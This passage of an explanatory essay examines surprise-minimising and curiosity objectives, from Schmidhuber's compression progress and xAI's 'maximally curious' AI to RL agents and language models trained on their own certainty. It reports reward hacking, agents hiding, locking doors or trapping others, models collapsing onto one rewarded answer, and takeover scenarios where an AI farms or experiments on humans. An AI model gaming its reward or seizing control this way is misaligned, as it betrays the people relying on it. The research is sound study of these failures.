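The claim that imitators are useless has held up only in part. Developers first train language models to predict text, most of it written by people, and a fast, cheap imitation of many people's knowledge has proved very useful. But developers then train the models to please people, which is the sort of added goal that Millidge expected.

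Millidge's claim that imitators are safe is more doubtful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, lists imitating people among the training signals that produce "uncontrolled and misaligned agency". He proposes instead to train an AI to understand, explain and predict, as an idealised scientist with no stake in the result would. Even on Millidge's own terms, an imitator's safety depends on how it chooses actions and where its data comes from. A machine that reproduced the frequencies in its record of human behaviour, instead of always choosing the most likely action, would do what one person in a million does about once in every million decisions. The record also has to be fixed, because a machine that keeps observing living people and can influence them can reduce its errors by making them easier to predict. Millidge mentions that these agents are prone to the dark room problem, but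 he doesn't discuss what they might do to the people they are predicting.

Millidge's other objection is more damaging to Ratoff, who opposes the "Humean" view that goals are separate from intelligence. A version of this view in AI is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Millidge answers that minimising sensory prediction error is just one of the goals a designer could choose, so Ratoff's machine is an example of the thesis. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, already works with whatever reward a designer writes.

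Millidge adds that predictive processing is, strictly speaking, a procedure for reducing errors rather than a goal, and it doesn't specify what the errors are between. A machine that reduces the difference between what its camera shows and what it predicted will learn to see. If a designer uses the same procedure to reduce the difference between the number of trees in a forest and a fixed value of zero, the machine will cut down the forest. Engineers who use predictive processing to control machines write in the desired state as a fixed prior expectation, which can encode any preferences.

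This reply works even if Ratoff is right that all general AI will have a predictive processing architecture. The bad actor he worried about could build such a machine and give it a harmful fixed expectation.

### Prediction error as a theory of human values

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, explains human values in terms of prediction error. He models the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which acts to keep its input near a set point, as a thermostat does. In his theory, a control system sends a positive signal when its prediction error is small and a negative one when the error is large, and "good" and "bad" are our names for how these signals feel. Familiar things would then feel good because they are easy to predict, and people who are hard to predict would seem creepy. Worley hoped that researchers could one day identify values by measuring neurons, which would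 involve much less guesswork than inferring them from behaviour.

The obvious degenerate optimum for an AI that served values defined this way would be to make everyone's life as predictable as possible. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that solitary confinement is bad despite being predictable, and that children and creative work are good even though they are unpredictable. Another noted that if values are states of the brain, an AI could satisfy them by acting directly on people's brains, as heroin does.

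Worley replied that some set points change slowly or never, and that surprise can feel good if one of the control systems predicts a certain amount of it. He admitted that explanations like these come close to just-so stories.

The AI researcher Abram Demski grants that one can always represent values as prediction errors, at least approximately, by choosing the right predictions. But choosing them requires knowing the values first. He also warns that behaviour can mislead. Someone who has found a few dishes they love will keep eating them, and an observer might conclude that they love familiarity. Any competent agent will seem to love familiarity once it knows its surroundings well, whatever it values.

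Demski adds that wanting something and predicting it affect plans differently. If I predict that a friend will lend me a car, I can plan a trip around it, but if I only want the car, I should consider what happens if the friend refuses.

Demski also thinks that freezing one of a system's predictions may just give the system a stubborn false belief. Predictive learning corrects each forecast after the event, which doesn't by itself reward the system for making events match its forecasts. He thinks the designer would have to add a second part that is rewarded for reducing the first part's prediction error. Another commenter partly disagreed, because a prediction can cover a whole sequence. Someone who expects to hear "Happy Birthday", for example, is implicitly predicting the next thirty seconds. If Demski is right, Ratoff's second step also needs this extra part, since a machine could otherwise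 predict that it will behave well and never learn to act on the prediction.

During the discussion, Worley accepted that "set point" was often a better term than "prediction". That seems to concede Demski's main point, because a thermostat set to 20°C doesn't predict that the room will be at 20°C. Worley may still be right that the brain consists of control systems, but somebody would have to find out what each one is set to, which is the original problem of finding out what people value. More recently, Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studies a related objective, expected prediction error, as an example of a goal defined by features of the agent itself instead of an outside task.

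Demski suggests that people enjoy making progress in understanding, so an orderly pattern pleases them only while they are still working it out.

### Schmidhuber's curious machines

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built a theory of curiosity on almost the same idea. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), an agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for ways to store it in fewer bits. Finding a regularity in the data makes this possible. Newton's law of gravity, for example, gives a much shorter description of many falling apples than a list of their positions. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and defines how interesting it is as the rate at which its beauty increases:

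I(D, O(t)) ~ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) the observer at time t, B the beauty and I the interestingness. The agent's reward is proportional to the number of bits it has just saved. With some invented figures for 1,000 bits of raw data:

| Source of the data | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
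| An unfamiliar pattern | 1,000 | 50 | 950, once |

Schmidhuber's objective rewards *becoming* simpler, so an agent gets no reward for staying in a dark room and needs no built-in expectation of food or daylight to avoid it. Schmidhuber says an agent would find both the dark room and static boring.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, discuss Schmidhuber's view in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, he wants to give superintelligent AI the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it has seen, and expects it to protect humans because humans produce science and art.

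Schmidhuber's own statements are more guarded. In an interview with The Hindu (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but would later have very little to do with humans. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American, he expects most of them to turn to the resources of space and tells readers not to think of humans as the crown of creation. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he still predicts that AIs will expand into space where humans can't follow. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he calls all attempts to guarantee friendly machines apparently doomed, because users will give their AIs many different goals.

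Under Schmidhuber's formula, an AI would lose interest in people once it had learned all it could about them, because it would then get no more reward from them than from the dark room. Until then, its interest might be unpleasant for them, since Schmidhuber's agent learns by choosing its own experiments, which could involve people.

Yudkowsky raised a further objection after a 2009 talk by Schmidhuber. An AI could build devices that each produce complicated data from a short "seed", as a computer's random number generator does, and then reveal the seed. In terms of the table, the data needs 1,000 bits before the seed is known and perhaps 50 afterwards, so the AI earns 950 bits. It can repeat this with a new seed. Yudkowsky and Soares say this could supply simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster than talking to humans. The trick works against objectives that reward compression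 progress as well as those that simply reward simplicity. Excluding data from such devices would require an extra rule, added because somebody had thought of this trick.

Schmidhuber's other reason for optimism is that AIs will find space more attractive than Earth. He told The Hindu that space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth, and that people are smarter than frogs but haven't exterminated them. He also conceded that humans have accidentally wiped out many species. Abundant resources in space may explain why an AI would expand there first, but they don't give it a reason to leave Earth alone afterwards.

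### The symmetry example

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares generalise the argument by imagining a superintelligence that cares only about symmetry. It could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently than people do. It therefore need not protect humans for their two matching halves or the many wheels they make.

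They then suppose that the AI has some odd notion of symmetry by which humans score very highly. It still has no reason to keep the humans who are alive now, because it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer a better one. It also has no reason to let them move freely, since it could fit in more humans by using fewer resources to store each one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these humans to end up in farms.

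Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people treat chickens. Chickens survive because nobody has a more efficient way of making eggs, but the cheapest way of getting eggs has put many of them in terrible conditions. Farmers have also bred chickens for meat until some can't walk. Conditions have improved in some places because some people care about chickens as well as eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well.

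This is hard to fault as a claim about what scores best. Under an objective that doesn't mention people, they would survive in freedom only if they were a better use of resources than every alternative, including less free versions of themselves, and that would be a remarkable coincidence.

The argument is weaker if the objective has diminishing returns, as curiosity might. Suppose an AI has 101 units of resources, and spends h on people and d on devices. If its score is h + 10d, it spends everything on devices. If its score is √h + 10√d, the first few units spent on people add a lot to the score, and the best split is 1 unit for people and 100 for devices. So an AI that values variety might keep some people. But it would still spend that one unit in whatever way produced the most interesting data, which needn't involve people's health or freedom. The argument also assumes an AI that pursues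 its objective very effectively and has no other preferences. A real training process might produce a less single-minded AI, though the objective itself would not be the reason.

### xAI and the maximally curious AI

Elon Musk has made a similar claim about xAI, the company he founded in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his argument that a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. Humanity may well be more interesting than its absence, but an AI would have other options, such as replacing people with something more interesting or keeping them in conditions chosen for the data they provide.

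Truth-seeking as a goal has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI that wanted as many truths as possible could get them by producing arithmetic equations. If "truth-seeking" means only that an AI reports what it believes, it is a good rule for the AI's answers but does not determine what the AI will do.

While he was an adviser to President Trump, Musk said that a maximally truth-seeking AI is important for understanding the universe (PolitiQuote, *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI*). He merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*), and he has continued to emphasise truth-seeking and curiosity this year.

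It is less clear whether Musk is confident that this will protect people. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. He adds that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there. If Mowshowitz is right about Musk's views, Musk could now regard a maximally curious AI as a success even if it left no people alive.

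## Simulated agents rewarded for low surprise: hiding, watching and freezing

Nobody has built Ratoff's machine, but since 2019 several teams have trained small agents to keep their own surprise low. Low surprise is an intrinsic reward, which the training program computes from the agent's own observations or beliefs, with no outside task score. The agents act in video games and on grids of coloured squares, where their behaviour is easy to check. They have learned about their world, hidden from it or taken control of it, depending on the world and on exactly what the reward measures.

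### Tetris without a score

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, took their inspiration from the free energy principle. People build houses and lay water pipes partly to shield themselves from surprises, so an agent that only tried to keep its world predictable might pick up useful skills along the way. At each step, the agent's reward is

r(s_t) = log p(s_t)

where s_t is the state of the world at step t and p is a model of which states are likely. This is minus the surprise, so familiar states earn the most. Training runs as a loop:

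1. An episode begins, such as one game, and the program starts a fresh record of states.
2. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, picks one on the basis of the current state, the current model and the number of steps so far.
3. The world changes, and the agent earns the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the new state.
4. The program adds the new state to the record and refits the model.
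5. After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more over a whole episode.

The model is usually built only from the current episode, so the agent's own actions partly determine what counts as familiar. Suppose the agent has spent seven steps in the dark and one in the light, and its model uses these frequencies as probabilities. Another step in the dark earns a reward of log₂(7/8) = −0.19 bits, and a step into the light earns −3 bits. After 99 steps in the dark and one in the light, a step into the light earns −6.6 bits.

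Berseth and colleagues tested the agent in worlds that become disorderly by themselves. In Tetris, pieces pile up in new arrangements unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 epochs (rounds of training), the agent played almost perfectly and never died, matching an agent trained directly to avoid dying. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty built more and more distinct patterns of Tetris blocks while their scores fell, and they jumped off the cliff.

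The team could also choose what the agent would find familiar. When they added a picture of a checkerboard to the record before a game of Tetris, the agent arranged the falling blocks to resemble it. The picture is an engineered version of the innate expectations that Friston used to explain why animals don't stay in the dark room, and both work as goals.

### Static worlds and places to hide

Tetris suits a surprise minimiser because doing nothing leads to chaos. To measure how far this holds elsewhere, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimiser, a novelty seeker and an agent that acted at random. In an unstable world, random behaviour already produces a lot of variety, so a novelty seeker can add little and a surprise minimiser can remove a lot. In a static world, the novelty seeker makes the bigger difference. The "relative entropy gap" is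 the sum of the two agents' differences from the random agent, and a negative gap indicates an unstable world. In Tetris, the difference was +1.5 for the novelty seeker and −11.9 for the surprise minimiser, a gap of −10.4. In the Atari game Berzerk, the differences were +17.2 and −2.9, a gap of +14.3.

The team expected their agent to do badly in most Atari games, and noted that in static environments it "may trivially find low entropy policies". A test from this year supports their view. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* put the same kind of agent in a fixed ten-by-ten maze with one exit, and reports that its best success rate averaged 1% over 15 training runs, whereas two novelty-seeking agents reached 100%. Nothing in the maze moved, so the agent could avoid surprise by staying where it was.

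An unstable world doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues trained a surprise minimiser on Space Invaders and Assault. It hid from the enemies and scored poorly, although the games' entropy gaps of −8.3 and −45.6 suggest they should suit it. On a grid of rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, the agent stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face the wall. A Tetris player can't hide like this because it always sees the whole board. Rewarding low surprise seems to produce skill only if the world is unstable and hiding is difficult, and the entropy gap measures only the instability.

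### The noisy television

Rewarding high surprise creates the opposite problem. A curious agent that finds a television showing random static may watch forever, because it can never predict the next picture. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) built a maze in which the agent carries the television. The agent can turn, walk forward or watch white noise, and it earns a point for finding a red box. Most of the curious agents did no better than an agent with no curiosity reward.

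The exception was an agent with a memory of its own prediction errors. A second network tries to reconstruct each error, and the agent's reward is the error in that reconstruction. Static always produces large prediction errors, but the second network soon learns to reconstruct them, so they earn little reward. This agent scored about 0.9, compared with 0.85 for the agent without curiosity, and did around 25% better than the same curiosity method without the memory.

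Fickinger and colleagues derive both traps from one equation. If no two states of the world can produce the same observation, then

H(observations) = average H(observation | state) + H(states)

The first term on the right is the noise within each state, such as static on a screen. The second is how evenly the agent spreads its time over states. A surprise minimiser minimises both by settling in the least noisy state, the dark room. A surprise maximiser spends time in each state in proportion to e^h, where h is that state's noise in nats. With three silent rooms and one room with 5 nats of noise, it spends e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98% of its time, in the noisy room.

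Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that for some rewards, realising that there is nothing to learn from static would not stop an agent from watching it. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a colourful display, or it can keep the display on and play with it. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, including the odds of each random colour.

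Either choice gives the agent 2 bits of surprise at the start. After that, an active display provides another bit every second step, indefinitely. So if the reward is surprise, every optimal policy skips the inspection, however patient the agent is. A reward based on empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe, has the same result because the display responds to the buttons. Better training would only make these agents play with the display more reliably.

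A reward for information about how the world works does better. Viteri and colleagues show that any strict improvement in exploration raises the agent's total information gain, provided that later gains are not discounted, there are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent starts by giving each of them some probability.

### Two policies in one body

Minimising surprise can lead an agent to dark rooms and maximising it can lead to televisions, but combining the two drives might correct both problems. In Adversarial Surprise, a method from Fickinger and colleagues, two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy's reward for each observation o_t is log p(o_t), much as in SMiRL. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of what the Control policy receives on its next turn, so the Explore policy is rewarded for leaving the agent in situations from which the Control policy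 can't easily return to low surprise.

Static is of little use to the Explore policy if the Control policy can move away from it. Suppose there are enough dark rooms that one is always within reach. The Control policy then removes the noise term from the equation, and the Explore policy can raise entropy only by varying which dark room the agent ends up in. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the agent will come within one turn's movement of every state rather than settling in a single dark room.

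The agent visited all four rooms of the grid during training, and it beat the rival methods in three of four Atari games. The plots include only the best three of six runs for each method, so they show the method's potential more than its typical performance.

One test had a dark room and a noisy room, with a door between them. The agent started in the noisy room. In each episode, the Control policy acted for 32 steps, then the Explore policy for 32, then the Control policy for another 32. At first the Control policy learned to find the door and go to the dark room. The Explore policy then learned to go back to the noisy room and walk to the point farthest from the door, so that the Control policy couldn't return to the dark room in time. The Control policy then learned to lock the door behind it during its first turn.

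Without an opponent, the agent could keep surprise low by going to the dark room. Competition with a second policy got it out of the dark room during exploration. But because the second policy could bring the noise back, the Control policy benefited from restricting what that policy could do, and the agent learned to lock itself in.

Another approach is to match the reward to the environment. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an agent one reward for raising surprise and one for lowering it, with a mechanism that favours whichever lets the agent change its level of surprise. An agent acting at random can't control that level, so a large change in either direction is taken as a sign of skill. The agent can therefore use different rewards in Tetris and a static maze, but a large fall in surprise could just as well come from hiding.

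*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* argues that switching keeps changing what the agent is learning to do. It proposes a single reward, the information gained about how the world works minus a penalty for unavoidable noise. The agent explores at first, then prefers quieter outcomes once it has nothing left to learn. On a grid of randomly moving butterflies, it caught 3.47 per episode, against 2.71 for SMiRL and 2.29 for a random walker. In the maze, its success rate peaked at 79% on average but fell to 4% by the end of training. The agent had learned the maze, and its reward gave it no reason to return to the exit. A standard novelty seeker caught 3.26 butterflies and peaked at 100% in the maze, so these tests give little reason to prefer the new reward.

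### Stopping what the agent can't see

The most direct way to stop an agent from hiding is to penalise it for uncertainty about things outside its view. Rhinehart and colleagues, whose agent with a goat and a fence appeared in the first section, tested this in an environment called TwoRoom. In the large version, the agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid but sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. One room is empty, and the other contains five bouncing particles, which the agent can stop permanently by "tagging" them.

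A neural network turns what the agent has seen so far into a belief q_t about the hidden state of the world, including particles that are out of view. The network also makes a prediction p_t before each new observation. The program keeps an average q̄ of all the beliefs in the episode. The team built several rewards from these quantities.

A made-up case with one particle shows how the rewards differ. The particle jumps at random among four squares, and the agent can face a blank wall (hide), look at the squares (watch) or tag the particle (stop). The table gives the reward per step in bits, long after the agent has settled on one of these:

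| Reward | Formula | Hide | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL, applied to observations | log p(o_t) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −H(q_t) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation | E[log q̄], averaged under q_t | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | −D_KL(q_t ‖ q̄) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Under SMiRL, hiding scores as well as stopping the particle and takes less effort. Information gain favours watching, because a moving particle keeps providing new information. Either watching or stopping the particle satisfies the certainty objective. Only niche creation makes stopping the particle the single best choice, because it penalises both not knowing where the particle is and seeing it in different places.

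The team's main reward, IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture), is niche creation plus the entropy of the current belief, a bonus meant to encourage exploration. In this simplified case, the bonus exactly cancels the penalty for hiding, so an agent that never looks and stays equally unsure at every step gets a perfect score of zero. The IC2 reward can therefore have the optimum the researchers wanted to avoid, even though their stated aim of low entropy over the situations the agent believes itself to be in rules it out.

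Their trained agents didn't find that solution. The team ran each method with three random seeds and 50 test episodes per seed. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room, and it stopped few of the particles and kept few in view. The information-gain agent found the particles and watched them without interfering, while the IC2 agent found and stopped them. On average across TwoRoom and two 3D environments, the two objectives that gave the most control were IC2 and the sum of niche creation and information gain. In several environments, IC2 did nearly as well as a policy with access to privileged information.

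The same behaviours appeared in the 3D environments. In a Doom arena with approaching monsters, the information-gain agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the middle of the screen. The IC2 agent rotated steadily and shot the monsters. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see, then turned back and forth to keep looking at the part of the arena it had just cleared.

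In a room with a bouncing box, the IC2 agent walked up to the box and froze it. The agent with the combined reward pinned the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that this agent allowed the box some movement because movement provides information. An agent rewarded for both control and information thus has a reason to keep whatever it traps moving.

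### From hiding to controlling

Agents that minimise surprise could take control of their surroundings before IC2. Fickinger and colleagues found that the SMiRL agent, placed in a grid room with flashing lights, learned to press a switch that stopped them. But an agent that is penalised for everything it is uncertain about can't avoid the penalty just by looking away, so it has a reason to stop every moving thing it knows about.

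A better model of the world can make the agent control its surroundings more. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent whose model didn't represent the moving objects might not move at all. To prevent this, they trained a separate exploration policy to seek out whatever the model predicted badly. In effect, this policy finds the moving objects so that the main policy can stop them.

The researchers expected that if several such robots shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to end its uncertainty about them. Their warning about living things, in the first section, rests on the same reasoning.

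Their exception for cases where cooperation would reduce uncertainty more offers limited protection. A neighbour who can't move is at least as predictable as one who cooperates, so cooperation reduces uncertainty more only if trapping the neighbour is difficult, might fail or would provoke others. A weak agent would often have reason to cooperate, but it would have less reason as it became more capable.

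One could instead score each robot on the others' uncertainty as well as its own. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes an evolutionary procedure that selects the behaviour of robots, first simulated and later real, by a score summed over the whole swarm. Behaviour that lowers one robot's surprise but raises the others' by more therefore worsens the score. But the swarm could also score very well if every robot stood still, and the score wouldn't include people outside the swarm.

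### A dark room for language-model agents

This year the dark room turned up in a much more practical setting. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. A completed task earned 10 points and a failed one nothing. Since success is rare early in training, Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation, such as where the agent would be and which objects it would see. With Φ_t as the accuracy of the prediction at step t, the extra reward was

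0.1 × (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

Over an episode these terms largely cancel, leaving at most 0.1 points, so completing the task still earns far more than predicting well. Even so, the models' predictions became perfect while their success rate fell to about zero, and they used up all 50 steps of each episode without finishing. In a final test on 140 games, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in none, while the same model trained without the prediction reward succeeded in 45%. All eleven runs that kept this reward and the standard training formula, across three model sizes, failed.

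Wang traces the cause to that formula, which scores each attempt by subtracting its group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If every attempt at a task fails, the remaining differences in reward are tiny and come largely from the prediction reward. For example, rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.07, so their scores are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the scores don't change. The model learns to seek familiar situations, fails more often, and so produces more groups in which only predictability counts.

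The written objective still favoured completing the task, so this dark room was a product of the training method. Wang confirmed this by removing the division, which restored the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 52.9%. The same model trained without the division and without any prediction reward reached 57.9%, so the prediction reward had added nothing measurable. (Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs, and differences of a few points mean little.)

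Wang could prevent a collapse by phasing out the prediction reward while the model was still improving, but once a collapse had happened, neither phasing out the reward nor removing the division reversed it.

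## Language models rewarded for their own certainty

Wang's household agents had a real task and received only a small extra reward for predictability. Since 2025, several teams have trained language models with certainty as the only reward, mainly to avoid needing answer keys. When a model is taught mathematics by reinforcement learning, a program normally compares its final answers with a key that somebody has to write. Writing the key gets harder as the questions do, and it is impossible when nobody knows the answers. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, its confidence might replace the key.

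A language model acts as both the forecaster and the neighbour from the first section's example, because it predicts words that it is about to write itself. It can therefore become more certain either by working out the answer or by writing something easier to predict.

### Three measures of certainty

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, V. During training, it writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

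Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, base the score on entropy. For a response y of T tokens, the reward is

R(y) = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

where H(p_t) is the entropy of the probabilities p_t(v) that the model gives to each vocabulary entry v at step t. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain of every token.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. It is the average divergence between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution U, which gives every entry the same probability:

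S(y) = (1/T) Σ_t D_KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(T|V|)) Σ_t Σ_v log(|V| p_t(v))

As a model approaches certainty, entropy approaches its minimum of zero, while self-certainty rises without limit. Suppose the vocabulary has four entries with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The entropy is 0.24 bits and the self-certainty is 3.0 bits. If the model cuts each of the small probabilities to 0.01%, the entropy falls to 0.004 bits and the self-certainty rises to 8.0 bits.

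Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ignore these probabilities and look only at final answers. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, usually samples 32 responses to each question and treats the most common answer as if it were correct:

r(y) = 1 if y's final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

After each update the new model votes again, so the labels change as the model does.

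### Early gains

All three rewards worked at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 competition maths problems without their answers. Its accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained with the answer key. On a coding test, which was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training with the answer key. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 67.4% to 77.0% on the maths test, slightly above the 75.8% it reached with the answer key.

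Some of the larger gains are less impressive than they look. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on school word problems rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but part of that gain came from learning to reply coherently, because before this training the model often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this by training other copies with a reward only for putting the answer in the required format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy across five tests was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the format reward and 57.7% with the entropy reward, so rewarding format alone produced about a third of the gain. The biggest improvement, from 11% to 27%, was on 30 problems from a hard school competition. For that test and three others, the team trained the model on the test questions, though without the answers. The fifth test, of school word problems, had a separate training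 set, and on it the format reward beat the entropy reward for three of the six models.

Rewarding a model for its own certainty should still improve its accuracy somewhat. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and it gives that answer half the time on those questions. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 40% = 47%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, an effect researchers call sharpening, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has learned no new mathematics.

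In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observed sharpening directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Only three answers changed, two from wrong to right.

### When the majority is wrong

He and colleagues also worked out how majority voting changes a model's answers. In each round, the algorithm maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the current model. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best solution for that round raises it to

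p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which means that the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β).

Take a question whose right answer is 12. The model answers 15 half the time and 12 on 40% of attempts. Among ten sampled responses there might be five 15s, four 12s and a 10, so each 15 earns a point and each 12 earns nothing. If β is such that the odds double in each round:

| Round | 15 (wrong) | 12 (right) | Other answers |
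|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

The reward rises throughout, and the right answer all but disappears.

He et al. state a general theorem that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability converges geometrically to 1, at a rate of e^(−1/β). The model eventually always gives the answer that had the majority at the start. Real training takes only one step towards the best solution in each round, so it progresses more slowly than the table shows. They extend the analysis to the other certainty rewards, which also shift probability towards the answers the model initially favoured.

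### How training collapses

The theorem treats each question separately. Under that assumption, the model that got 47% of its answers right would level off at 70%. Real models can do much worse, because the same network answers every question and may learn one response that earns a high reward on all of them.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that when a majority vote sets the reward, a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. A model that is always right earns the same reward. If the constant answer is easier to learn than mathematics, long enough training may well produce a model that gives it.

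Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed a model doing this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward, and its results improved before collapsing after about 500 steps. The model could evidently still do the science at step 846, when one response correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and another correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel. Yet both gave 0 as the final answer and earned full reward, because every other sampled response also gave 0. This also breaks the theorem's assumption of a stable majority, since 0 was probably not the most common answer to the sucrose question at the start.

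In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, a maths-specialised model with 7 billion parameters was trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At first it improved about as fast as a copy trained with the answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer each time. The objective included a penalty for diverging from the original model, but its weight was only 0.001, so a divergence of 10 nats subtracted 0.01 points, while each agreeing answer added 1 point.

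Entropy rewards can fail much sooner. When Zhao and colleagues used one to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model printed the same character whatever the prompt after only a few updates. It tended to repeat itself even before training, and repetition easily lowers entropy because after a long run of one character, the next is nearly certain to be the same.

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems and tuning the settings for each reward separately:

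| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became far too short |
| Negative entropy, averaged over tokens | Responses filled up with repetition |
| Log-probability of the chosen tokens, averaged | Responses filled up with repetition |

The last three follow from arithmetic. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%, so a model rewarded for high probability gains by stopping early. A model rewarded for low average entropy gains by adding predictable tokens. Ten tokens with 1 bit of entropy each average 1 bit, but adding 90 predictable tokens lowers the average to about 0.1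 bits.

The evidence on self-certainty is mixed. Zhao and colleagues report that it resisted exploitation as long as the model being trained also did the scoring. Rahman and colleagues found that training on it collapsed in every setting they tried, after about 200 steps for a maths-specialised model. Training length may explain part of the difference, since one pass through Zhao and colleagues' training set takes only about 59 updates at 128 problems per update.

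He and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by varying the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty for divergence and the number of responses per question. These settings changed when the collapse came, but nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings combined, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The team concludes that the limit is fundamental.

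That prediction may not hold for every model, since most of the tuning used a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. One of Rahman and colleagues' models, specialised for maths, held up under majority voting for as long as they trained it. But the reward does not protect such a model, because giving the same answer to every question would still score at least as well as anything it is doing.

### When training stayed stable

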